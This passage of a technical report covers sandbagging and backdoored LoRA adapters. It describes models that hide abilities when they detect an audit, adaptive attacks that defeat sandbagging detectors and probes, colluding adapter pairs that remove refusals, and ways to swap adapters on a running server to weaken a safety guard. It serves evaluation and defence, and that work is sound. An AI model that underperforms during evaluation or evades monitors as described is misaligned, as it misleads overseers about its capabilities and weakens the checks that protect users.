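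If evaluators can't write good answers but can recognise them, they can use reinforcement learning. In experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, this recovered most of the hidden programming ability but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model produced too few right answers to reward. They say their experiments don't cover a developer who deliberately makes a model resist elicitation.

Hofstätter and colleagues later compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on circuit-broken ones, which had been trained further to disrupt their internal states whenever the password was missing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that they found prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities, but steering the model's internal activations failed. They recommended fine-tuning, the only method that worked on some of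 the models.

### An auditing game

These researchers knew that their models had locks, but an evaluator usually has to find out whether a model has one. Taylor and colleagues used a game between two teams to test whether evaluators can do this. The red team prepared two sandbagging models and three honest ones, and gave two of the honest models harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The blue team had to identify the sandbagging models, first without training the models and then with permission to train them.

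The table shows the blue team's final estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Estimate before training | Estimate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with quirks | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, with quirks | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

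The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After 160 hours of work in the first phase, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a real weaker model, so Cedar's mistakes looked natural.

The blue team's most instructive mistake was about Yew, a copy of its small honest reference model with added layers that did nothing. The team expected a model of that apparent size to be more capable, so it read Yew's ordinary failures as suspicious. An evaluator can easily make the same mistake when a score merely seems low for a model's size.

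Training on a single worked example raised Cedar's scores sharply, which exposed it. The blue team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises. Later analysis showed that training on one example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. A large rise after training can therefore exaggerate how much ability was hidden.

Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions after one example, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than proving it. An evaluator who only needs to know how dangerous a model is can use the higher score without determining why the first one was low.

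With one blue team and so few models, the game can't provide reliable error rates. Its rules also barred the team from trying to work out which original model each model came from, so the team couldn't compare a suspect with its unmodified version. Someone carefully evaluating an adapter should be able to make that comparison.

### An adapter that fails only during an audit

In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built sandbagging adapters, which made small open models hide their ability to solve school maths problems whenever the prompt signalled an audit. The table gives results for one adapter on Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights.

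| Test | Without the audit signal | With the audit signal |
|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 50.5% | 2.0% |
| Plain arithmetic | 97% | 97% |
| General multiple-choice questions | 57.0% | 55.5% |
| Maths-related multiple-choice questions | 49.7% | 52.9% |

On 200 word problems, the model went from 101 correct answers to 4. An evaluator who saw only the last column might think the model could calculate but struggled with problems written in words. Its normal results on the other tests would make that explanation more believable.

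The attack was fairly repeatable. When the researchers trained eight more adapters the same way, seven hid the ability, while the eighth lowered the score by only four points. They tested five of the working adapters more fully, and two also raised the arithmetic score when the audit signal appeared, in one case from 84% to 97%. Such side effects could give an evaluator a clue, but the other three adapters had none.

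Soopal and colleagues then tried several detectors. One compared the text of answers given with and without the audit signal, and its AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.560 against an adaptive attacker. The 0.560 figure comes from a closely related adapter, which reduced the maths score from 42.5% to 2.5%.

This detector measured features such as answer length but not whether the answers were right. Anyone who knows the signal well enough to make the comparison could grade both sets of answers instead, and would easily notice a fall from 50.5% to 2.0%. The result is still a good reason to distrust a detector that has been tested against only one fixed attack.

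The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. A probe trained to separate the sandbagging model from its base model did so perfectly, but it also flagged 99% of the examples from harmless adapters, so it was detecting fine-tuning rather than sandbagging. Probes trained to separate sandbagging adapters from similar harmless ones worked within one training run but passed the researchers' test on only one of five new runs. Using more varied harmless adapters raised this to two of five.

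*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* reports a similar failure. Deception probes caught 89% of sandbagging cases when the comparison mixed different models, but only 2% when the honest and sandbagging examples came from the same model, because the probes had learned to tell models apart. In the auditing game, by contrast, deception probes gave Cedar high scores, although the quirks of Baobab and Oak set off false alarms. Before using a probe on an adapter, an evaluator should therefore test the probe on several harmless adapters for the same base model.

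Small differences in wording can also determine whether an adapter sandbags. Soopal and colleagues trained eight other adapters that lowered maths scores by 40 to 84.5 points when the audit signal appeared in one prompt. None caused a comparable loss with a shorter prompt containing the same signal. If a detector did not flag these adapters under the shorter prompt, it would not have missed any sandbagging.

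All this work used school maths problems and fairly small models. It shows that an adapter can falsify a score very selectively, but it does not show that the same method would hide a complex ability such as planning a cyberattack.

### Comparing ways to recover a hidden ability

Evaluators have several alternatives to watching for suspicious answers. What they can use depends first on their access to the model.

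| Method | Access to the model | What else the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the task | Permission to fine-tune | Correct answers, or a way to grade answers |
| Adding noise to the weights | Permission to change the weights | Many repeated test runs |
| Checking consistency across paraphrases | Answers only | Several versions of each question |
| Editing one internal direction | Internal activations | Examples of honest and sandbagging runs |
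| Changing selected attention heads | Internal activations | Examples of honest and sandbagging runs, plus correct answers for the strongest version |

**Training on the task** has the best record, but the training examples have to match the test conditions. Soopal and colleagues trained their sandbagging model on 50 correct maths solutions without the audit signal, and its score with the signal fell from 4% to 1%. The model could already solve such problems without the signal, so this training probably did little to change its behaviour when the signal was present.

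An earlier trial on a smaller model included the signal in the training examples. Correct answers with the signal rose from 1 to 6 out of 25, close to the 7 the model got without it. The experiment was tiny and its records are incomplete, but the result is consistent with the auditing game, where training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking score. Training the models in that game to stop refusing requests didn't recover any hidden performance either.

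**Weight noise**, meaning random changes to a model's weights, may disrupt sandbagging before it damages the ability itself. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that noise raised scores in models told to underperform and in password-locked models. Noise never improved password-locked models that received the password, which suggested that a rise in score under noise might be a useful warning sign of sandbagging.

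Taylor and colleagues got a much weaker result. They divided a model's best score at any noise level by its score without noise. This ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 where it wasn't. At those averages, a model that scores 40% without noise would rise to 43.8% if it was sandbagging and 41.5% if it wasn't. Choosing the best of many noisy runs also tends to raise the score by chance, so a small rise is weak evidence of sandbagging.

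**Consistency checks** need only the model's answers. *Same Question, Different Lies* proposes asking the same question in several ways. A model that lacks an ability should be confused in much the same way each time, while one hiding it has to choose how to appear weak and may do so inconsistently.

In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, a check of this kind caught 67% of sandbagging cases with a false-positive rate of 5%. If an evaluator initially put the chance of sandbagging at 10%, a flag would raise that estimate to about 60% and a pass would lower it to about 4%. The check therefore gives useful evidence and takes few resources to run. However, Soopal and colleagues did not try it on their adapters, and they name it as a natural next target for an adaptive attack.

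Changing the apparent purpose of a question may reveal more than changing its wording. *Playing Dumb* pairs formal biosecurity questions that look like test items with casual versions that look like ordinary users' questions. Models instructed to sandbag showed accuracy differences of over 50% between the two versions. An evaluator could also ask the model whether it sandbags, but this is much less reliable. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cedar wrongly answered "no" to a question about password locking, and an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion weights falsely confessed on 6 of 11 questions about sandbagging.

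### What the work inside models adds

In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) look for the place in a model where sandbagging changes the answer. In their account, early layers write a signal to sandbag along one direction of the model's internal state, and a later layer uses it to determine the answer. An edit should undo the sandbagging if it comes after the model last writes the signal and before the model first uses it.

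To find the direction at a given layer, they average the internal states from honest runs and from sandbagging runs, then subtract one average from the other. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives a direction v. If h is the current state and t is the average honest value along v, the edit is

h → h + (t − h·v)v

For example, let h = (5, 0), v = (0.6, 0.8) and t = 8. The state's value along v is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, which is 5 below t. Adding 5v gives (8, 4), whose value along v is 8. The edit doesn't change the part of the state at right angles to v, which may hold information the model needs to answer the question.

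They measure success by how much of the gap in accuracy the edit closes:

recovery = (edited score − sandbagging score) / (honest score − sandbagging score)

A single edit recovered at least 70% of the gap in 28 of 33 runs, with a median of 96%. If an edit did as well on Soopal and colleagues' adapter, it would raise the maths score from 2.0% to about 48.6%. But the edit failed on all 15 circuit-broken models, where many layers change the state and the answer together.

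Inserting the internal record that a password leaves in the model's attention layers restored the full ability, even in circuit-broken models. Records made from two wrong passwords worked about as well as the record from the right one, so the evaluator didn't always need the right password. Changing the password's format reduced recovery to between 60% and 70%.

The main obstacle for an evaluator is that the method needs honest runs, because someone who can already make the model perform honestly can just record that score. The method would be more useful if a direction found on one task worked on another, and some evidence suggests it can. Tan and colleagues found similar recovery on a second set of science questions, and *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* also reports success across datasets. That paper's edit matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice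 questions for eleven password-locked models, which overturns part of Hofstätter and colleagues' conclusion about steering.

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's attention heads as a network and connects two heads when their outputs vary together across questions. When a prompt told a model to sandbag, groups of related heads had fewer connections within them. This happened in all four models with each of the four methods used to form the groups.

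They then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections. This recovered more ability than switching off random heads did on average, and honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 points. A stronger version uses correct answers to train a few new numbers for each selected head. The next table shows the accuracy of Mistral models trained to sandbag, which is closer to the adapter problem than telling a model to sandbag in a prompt.

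| Method | Password-locked base model | Password-locked chat model | Circuit-broken base model | Circuit-broken chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five example answers in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Weight noise | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Training selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

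Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly on the password-locked models, probably in part because the researchers used few training examples. Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. Of the methods in the table, putting five examples in the prompt worked best on the password-locked base model and came within a point of the best on the password-locked chat model. However, prompting had misled the blue team in the auditing game. Since no method did best everywhere, an evaluator should try several and keep the highest score that holds up on new questions.

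### A procedure for evaluators

Suppose an evaluator receives the Qwen model with the adapter from Soopal and colleagues' experiment. The standard test prompt happens to contain the audit signal, so the model scores 2.0% on maths problems. The evaluator doesn't know that the model would score 50.5% without the signal.

1. Fix and hash the exact model tested.
2. Obtain the base model and every adapter.
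3. Repeat the test with the adapter removed.
4. Vary anything that suggests a test.
5. Train the model on the task.
6. Confirm that the deployed model matches.

The evaluator should load the files on its own machine and record the file hashes, settings and prompts in a signed document. This ties the 2.0% score to one combination of files, so nobody can later attach it to another. The record doesn't show whether the score reflects the model's real ability. If the developer offers only remote access, the evaluator can't be sure that every question went to the same model.

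The developer should hand over the base model and all adapters, including any that it attaches only for testing or plans to add at release. The evaluator can check the base model against the original publisher's copy. If the developer has merged an adapter into the base model, subtracting the publisher's weights from the developer's will expose the change, and a lens for reading weight changes may suggest what it does. In this case, the evaluator would learn that an adapter exists, but not that it hides 48.5 points of maths ability.

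Running the same test without the adapter would probably show that the low score doesn't reflect the model's real ability. Soopal and colleagues don't give the base model's score on these problems, but they chose problems that the models could otherwise solve. If the base model scored around 50%, the adapted model's 2.0% would look very suspicious. The low score could still have an honest explanation, such as a deliberate restriction, so the evaluator should ask what the adapter is for.

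Removing the adapter would not help if the base model itself was sandbagging. It would also fail if the adapter had both taught the ability and hidden it, because the base model alone would lack the ability and score badly. Evaluators therefore still need to test the base model and adapter together.

The evaluator can vary the signs of a test by removing the audit signal, rewriting questions as ordinary requests and changing the surrounding instructions. These changes could reveal much of a model's hidden ability. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) told a Llama model to sandbag on questions about hazardous knowledge, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding a note that the model was in real use recovered 83% of the lost accuracy, while steering its internal activations recovered at most 25%. However, this model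 was sandbagging because it was instructed to, and an adapter trained to respond to one exact signal might ignore such a note.

The difference between 2.0% and 50.5% is so large that each variation needs few questions. On 20 new questions, a model with 50% accuracy has about a 0.02% chance of getting two or fewer right, while a model with 2% accuracy has a 99% chance. The evaluator could test 100 variations with 2,000 questions and expect about a 2% risk of a false alarm. However, the score would stay near 2.0% if none of the variations removed the signal. It could stay near 50.5% if the evaluator started from an ordinary prompt and never came across the signal.

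Training should use the same task and the exact prompt that produced the low score. In this case, training on examples that contain the audit signal might bring the score close to 50.5%, while training on examples without it could leave the score near 2.0%. The evaluator should hold back some questions for the final test and train the base model in the same way for comparison. If both models improve by 10 points, they may have learned the task during training, but if only the adapted model improves by more than 40 points, hidden ability is a better explanation.

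Training can also raise a model's score by teaching it to copy. In the auditing game, training on one example raised most models to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves. An evaluator deciding on safeguards should still take such a score seriously, since anyone who can fine-tune the model could reach it too.

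Once the model is in use, someone with access to the server can compare its files and settings with the signed record. This would catch a developer who tested the model with an adapter that always suppressed maths and then removed the adapter before deployment. The comparison would miss the adapter in this example because the tested and deployed files would be identical, even though the model would score 2.0% whenever the audit signal appeared and 50.5% for ordinary users.

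An outsider can send the deployed model the same test questions, along with versions that look like normal use. Twenty maths problems would usually be enough to tell a model that scores 50.5% from one that scores 2.0%, if the outsider tests the right ability. To detect whether a provider has substituted another model entirely, *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. It also tests for providers that send only some requests to a substitute. For four pairs of comparable models, the substitute had to receive between 34% and 75% of requests before one round of questions detected it 95% of the time. A second round lowered that range to between 22% and 55%.

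Those substitutes were different models with different knowledge. A small adapter may leave almost all of the base model's knowledge unchanged, so a general fingerprint could easily miss it. An evaluator with only remote access should therefore repeat the specific tests that affected the risk rating, without warning the provider.

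## Controlling adapters in use and responding to a suspect one

A check against a signed record shows a server's state only at the moment of the check. After the hypothetical bank's fraud adapter passes every test, an engineer could still load a second adapter beside it, replace it with another under the same name, or turn down its strength. Any of these changes could make the guard miss fraud while the tested file stays unchanged on disk.

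### How an adapter's effect can change after testing

The safest time to load adapters is when the server starts. vLLM can load a fixed list at start-up and then switch between them for each request. KServe's *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService*, a manual page for software that runs models on groups of servers, gives the switching time as about 1 to 5 milliseconds. A company can therefore serve many adapters without adding any to a running server.

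vLLM can also load adapters while it runs, though its developers leave this option off by default. In vLLM's *Security*, a guide for operators, they warn that it "is not a secure operation" and advise anyone who needs it to let only trusted administrators reach the loading commands. Red Hat (2026) reports that the option still turns up on production servers, because staff copy settings from development machines without reviewing them. When it is on, someone with access to the commands can load an adapter, use it and unload it, leaving little trace beyond ordinary success messages.

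Setting a password on a vLLM server is only a partial fix, because it protects the commands for loading adapters but leaves some others open, including one that updates the model's weights. vLLM's developers therefore recommend putting a reverse proxy, a program that filters incoming commands, in front of the server to pass on only those that users need.

An adapter's strength can change too. llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, applies a scale of 1 to every adapter named at start-up. An operator can change the scale while the server runs, and any request can override it. At a scale of 1 the guard behaves as it did in testing, and at 0 it is only the base model. The server's list of adapters shows only the server-wide scale, so it could show 1 while some requests run at 0.

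Honest mistakes can have similar effects. vLLM has a performance setting that applies adapters to only some kinds of matrix. If the fraud adapter changes both attention and feed-forward matrices, and an engineer limits the server to attention matrices, the guard loses part of what it learned. For some models, the operator also has to declare how an adapter's file is laid out, and a wrong declaration produces garbage answers without an error at loading. Some models that handle images and sound have a default adapter for each. vLLM allows only one adapter per prompt, so it applies neither default to a message containing both images and sound.

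### An approved list, separate rights and a log

The bank already has a signed record of the combination it tested, including a hash of every file. It now needs to ensure that the server loads only files that match that record. vLLM's documented loading command takes a name and a file location, not a hash, so the bank can write a small program that hashes the files before the server starts, compares them with the record and stops the launch if anything differs. It should also make the files read-only so nobody can change them between the check and the load.

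Red Hat similarly recommends keeping adapters in a private store, identifying them by their SHA-256 hashes and never downloading them from a public hub when a server starts. It also recommends rules that block any server with run-time loading enabled, instead of only sending an alert. Red Hat sells software that enforces such rules, but operators can follow most of this advice with other tools.

To keep approval separate from loading, the bank might divide the rights like this:

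| Who | Sign an approval | Restart the server | Change the checking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security officer | Yes | No | No |
| Engineers and contractor | No | Yes | No |
| Platform team | No | No | Yes |
| AI coding agent | No | No | No |

An engineer who wanted to run a tampered adapter would then have to get help from the security officer or the platform team, or deceive one of them. The coding agent can still prepare an update for a person to install. A small company may not have enough staff to divide the work this way, but it can at least require two people for every adapter change.

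The bank also needs a log of which adapter handled each request. Each entry should contain the time, the request's number, the hashes of the base model and adapters, the adapters' scales and the guard's verdict. The hashes are necessary because both vLLM and Hugging Face's software can replace an adapter's weights and keep its name. Suppose the guard checks 20 messages a minute, and someone replaces the fraud adapter at 14:10 and restores it at 15:40. The adapter's name would stay the same in the log, but its hash would be different for those 90 minutes, so the bank would know which 1,800 messages to check again.

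A reverse proxy alone can't produce this log, because requests identify the adapter only by name. The server has to add the hash it recorded when it loaded the adapter. The server should send each entry immediately to another machine, where its administrators can't edit the entry.

The bank can also send the guard the same 20 test messages every ten minutes and compare its word probabilities with stored values. A different adapter or scale would probably shift the probabilities by more than rounding does, even if the verdicts stayed the same. A swap lasting a few minutes could still happen between checks and be missed.

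### Adapters that are harmful only in combination

Testing each adapter separately can also miss harm that appears only when adapters are combined. In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) showed that two adapters that each seem harmless can make a model much less likely to refuse harmful requests when they run together. One adapter taught the model to write like Shakespeare, the other improved its mathematics, and both performed those tasks well. With both running, the model complied with harmful requests in ordinary wording, without needing a trigger.

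Ding tested the pair on models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. On one standard set of harmful requests, the Qwen model with either adapter alone gave no harmful answers. With both, it gave harmful answers to 100% of the requests according to one AI judge and 91.1% according to another. The Llama model's rate reached 98.2%. The rates were lower on a harder set of requests not used in training, but the pattern was the same. Refusals of harmless requests stayed between 0.4% and 3.0% throughout, so ordinary users would have noticed nothing odd.

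As a control, Ding combined each of the two adapters with an unrelated coding adapter, and the model still refused most harmful requests. Merging alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the failure. A check of the adapters' weights did not clearly separate the colluding pair from harmless adapters. But Ding tested chat models, not safety monitors, and trained the two adapters to work together, so the study doesn't show that unrelated adapters from a hub are likely to combine this way by accident.

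Unrelated adapters can damage a model in other ways, though. *Audit Before You Merge* (November 2026) examined the effects of merging adapters that had passed basic checks. Plain merging lowered a model's score by 10.5 points on school mathematics and 18.3 points on programming. A method that halved each adapter's contribution left the scores about where they had been. The checks also found that two of four candidate adapters for a Mistral model came from a different version of the base model. A bank whose guard got worse after adding an adapter would therefore have to consider incompatibility as well as sabotage.

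Testing every possible combination quickly becomes expensive. With 100 adapters, the number of pairs is

100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950

and the number of groups of three is

100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700

If each test takes ten minutes, one machine would need 34 days to test all the pairs and a little over three years to test all the groups of three. Ding gives the example of a hub with 10,000 adapters, which would have almost 50 million pairs.

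An operator needs to test only the adapter combinations it permits. The bank permits one combination, its fraud adapter with its Polish adapter at fixed scales, so it has one to test. A company that has 100 adapters but permits only 12 combinations has 12 tests to run, and it repeats a test only when something in that combination changes. Ding's pair would have failed such a test at once, because the model complied with plainly worded harmful requests.

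The reply works only if the server refuses every other combination. vLLM's limit of one adapter per prompt helps, although someone could merge several adapters into one file beforehand. llama.cpp can run several adapters at once, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a command that activates a list of them. The server should also keep each adapter's scale fixed, because a combination that is safe at one scale may not be safe at another. A backdoor could also require both a particular combination and a trigger, and a test of ordinary requests would miss it.

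A hub can't rely on the same reply, because it doesn't know which adapters its users will combine. It could start by testing the riskiest pairs, such as those from a single uploader. If 2,500 uploaders had published four adapters each, there would be 15,000 such pairs, which 100 machines could test in about a day. An attacker could avoid this check by using two accounts, so a hub would also want to test adapters that people often download together.

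### Rejecting suspicious inputs with LoRAScan

The controls described so far keep the approved adapter in place, but that adapter could contain a backdoor that every test missed. LoRAScan, a method developed by Obidov, Guo and two colleagues, checks each input for signs of a trigger while the adapter is in use. It needs access to the adapter's internal numbers, so the operator can't merge the adapter into the model first.

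An adapter attaches to a model at many sites, each one matrix in one layer. At every site, the adapter's matrix A turns the model's internal state for each token into r numbers. Obidov and Guo found that a trigger often makes these numbers unusually large for just a few tokens. LoRAScan uses this pattern in five steps.

1. The operator runs 40 ordinary prompts through the model. The prompts need no labels, and the operator doesn't need any examples of a trigger.
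2. For each prompt and site, the program finds the overall size of the r numbers at every token. If M is the largest size and m the average, the spike score is s = M ln(1 + M/m).
3. The program keeps the 5% of sites where the spike score varied least across the ordinary prompts. An adapter with 224 sites would have about 11 left to watch.
4. It subtracts each site's average score from the new score, divides by the site's standard deviation and averages the results over the selected sites. It sets a rejection threshold a fixed distance above the median result for the ordinary prompts.
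5. When a new input arrives, the program calculates the same average. If the result is above the threshold, it rejects the input before the model starts to answer.

Suppose the sizes at one site are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 for a five-token prompt. Both M and m are 2, so the spike score is 2 ln 2, or about 1.4. For a second prompt, the sizes are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. The average, m, is still 2, but M is 6, so the spike score is 6 ln 4, or about 8.3. If the spike scores of ordinary prompts at this site average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the second prompt's score is 13.6 standard deviations above that average.

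Obidov and Guo tested LoRAScan on 75 backdoored adapters, covering five model families, five kinds of attack and three hidden behaviours. It rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered inputs, and at least 94.95% for every pairing of model family and behaviour. Choosing the right sites mattered a great deal, as LoRAScan caught 81.24% of triggered inputs when it watched all sites and only 54.94% when it watched a random 5%.

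The method also wrongly rejected 3.41% of clean inputs, and 7.3% in the worst pairing. If the scores had followed a normal distribution, its threshold would have wrongly rejected only about 0.1%, so an operator shouldn't trust the theoretical figure. The bank should use customers' messages for the first step, because general prompts may produce different scores.

At 20 messages a minute, the bank's guard reads 28,800 a day. An error rate of 3.41% would hold up about 980 harmless messages a day. If five messages a day contained a trigger, only about one held message in 200 would be a real attack. The bank should therefore send held messages to a second monitor instead of blocking them. The delay for other customers would be small, since LoRAScan took about 30 milliseconds per input in the tests.

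Obidov and Guo acknowledge that an attacker who knows about LoRAScan might train an adapter to avoid it, but they did not test this. The 98.49% figure therefore applies to existing attacks and could be much lower against a new one. LoRAScan looks for inputs that differ from ordinary ones, so it would probably not detect an adapter that weakens a guard on every input. It is also not designed for Ding's colluding pair, which has no trigger to detect.

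### What to do when an adapter looks suspicious

Suppose the bank's second monitor starts flagging fraudulent messages that the guard has passed, and all of them mention the same payment service. The bank doesn't yet know whether this is a backdoor, a training fault or a wrong setting. It should still act as if the adapter were malicious, because leaving a bad guard in place for a week could cost far more than running a substitute.

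The bank first stops sending messages to the suspect guard and has the second monitor or its staff take over. Switching off only the adapter could let more fraud through, because a general base model may recognise even less of it. The bank then checks its other servers for the adapter's hash and looks for models into which someone has merged the adapter.

Before unloading the adapter, the bank copies everything that might serve as evidence, including the weights, configuration, chat template, signatures, logs and, if possible, the weights in the server's memory. The weights in memory may differ from the file on disk, and unloading the adapter could destroy them. Investigators need these copies to work out whether the supplier planted the behaviour or someone at the bank swapped the adapter. The bank should store them offline, where no server can load them by mistake.

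The bank then returns to a known version. One of the reference adapters that it trained on its own messages is a safer choice than the previous version of the fraud adapter, even if it catches slightly less fraud, because the previous version may come from the same stranger and have the same fault. The server refuses records with old numbers, so the bank has to sign a new record even when it restores an old file.

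The bank should then re-score the messages the guard passed, using a second monitor. The log shows when the suspect file was first used to answer a request, which may be long before anyone noticed a problem. After 30 days the guard would have checked 864,000 messages. A second monitor that wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages would flag about 17,000 of them, and at two minutes each, one person would need 14 weeks to read them all, so the bank should begin with messages that led to payments. If the missed frauds share a phrase, staff can search the whole archive for it. The bank can do this only if it has kept the messages, so it has to decide in advance how long it may store them.

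If the bank used the guard's verdicts to train another model, that model may also have learned to ignore the same fraud. If the suspect adapter was part of an AI judge, every grade the judge gave is in doubt. The bank should search its signed records for the adapter's hash and repeat every evaluation that depended on it, including those of approved combinations. It should also examine other adapters from the same source.

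Finally, the bank should tell the hub and the supplier what it found, and include the adapter's hash so that other users can check their own copies. If someone at the bank or an intruder replaced the file, the bank will have to cancel the passwords and keys that gave them access, as well as change the adapter.

### Discarding an adapter or cleaning it

A defender with a suspect adapter can discard it or try to remove the hidden behaviour. Discarding it is usually better, because the base model is unchanged and a new adapter takes little computing to train. Removing the behaviour makes more sense when nobody can replace the adapter, for example because its training data no longer exists, or when someone has merged it into a base model and lost the original model.

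Obidov and Guo compared several ways of cleaning the same 75 adapters. The table shows how often triggered inputs still produced the hidden behaviour, averaged over the five model families. Pruning removed weights that seemed unimportant, and the compression method was quantization.

| Treatment | Complying with harmful requests | Adding negative remarks | Refusing harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
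| None | 86.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Retraining on clean examples | 29.2% | 1.1% | 7.1% |
| Pruning | 82.3% | 82.4% | 72.0% |
| Compression | 85.3% | 100% | 100% |

Compression did almost nothing, and pruning did little in most cases. Retraining worked far better but had a serious side effect. On Llama 3, it reduced compliance with harmful requests from 86.5% to 51.9% when the trigger was present, but raised it from 2.6% to 51.9% when the trigger was absent, so the model was still unsafe and no longer needed a trigger. A bank that retrained its guard would therefore also have to retest it on ordinary messages.

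More selective pruning can do much better. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, search for words that act like triggers, find the internal units most closely tied to the hidden behaviour and remove only those. Changing 0.1% of these units cut the success rate of attacks by more than 95% on six open models and kept 97% of normal performance on average. The reduction is relative, so an attack that worked 90% of the time might still work up to 4.5% of the time. That would be a large improvement for most chatbots, but fraudsters who knew the trigger could keep sending messages until one worked.

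Whether pruning works also depends on the hidden behaviour. In *ToxScreen* (2026), heavy pruning reduced a refusal-suppressing backdoor to about 2%, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell to about 30%, where guessing would give 25%. A backdoor that changed the tone of the model's answers survived pruning and sometimes grew stronger as the model got worse.

Another approach is to plant a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to forget it, in the hope that the unknown backdoor disappears too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments of this kind. Planting the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and the forgetting step removed almost all the rest. In models with up to four backdoors, removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others.

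The same idea failed in *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), which studied a model that finds documents for an AI agent. The method removed the harmless backdoor but left the original in place. Ordinary retraining did no better, even after pruning. The trigger lowered the agent's score on one set of questions by 28.4 points before cleaning and by 28.6 to 30.1 points afterwards. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a search model works differently from a chatbot, but a defender can't assume that a cleaning method that works on one type of model will work on another.

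A backdoor that seems to be gone may also be easy to restore. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), models cleaned by pruning regained their backdoors after a small amount of further poisoned training. Models cleaned by removing certain directions from the weights resisted this better. This matters if an operator plans to keep training a cleaned adapter on outside data.

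Anyone who cleans an adapter also has to show that the cleaning worked. The bank can't measure this unless it has found a trigger. If it has, it can add that trigger to 300 fraudulent messages. If the cleaned guard catches them all, the trigger probably causes misses less than about 1% of the time. There could still be a second trigger that nobody has found.

The bank should therefore discard its fraud adapter, since it can train another on its own messages. An operator who must keep a cleaned adapter should treat it as a new, untrusted file, with a new hash, a full set of tests and a new approval. Running it with LoRAScan and a second monitor would give some protection against whatever the cleaning left behind.
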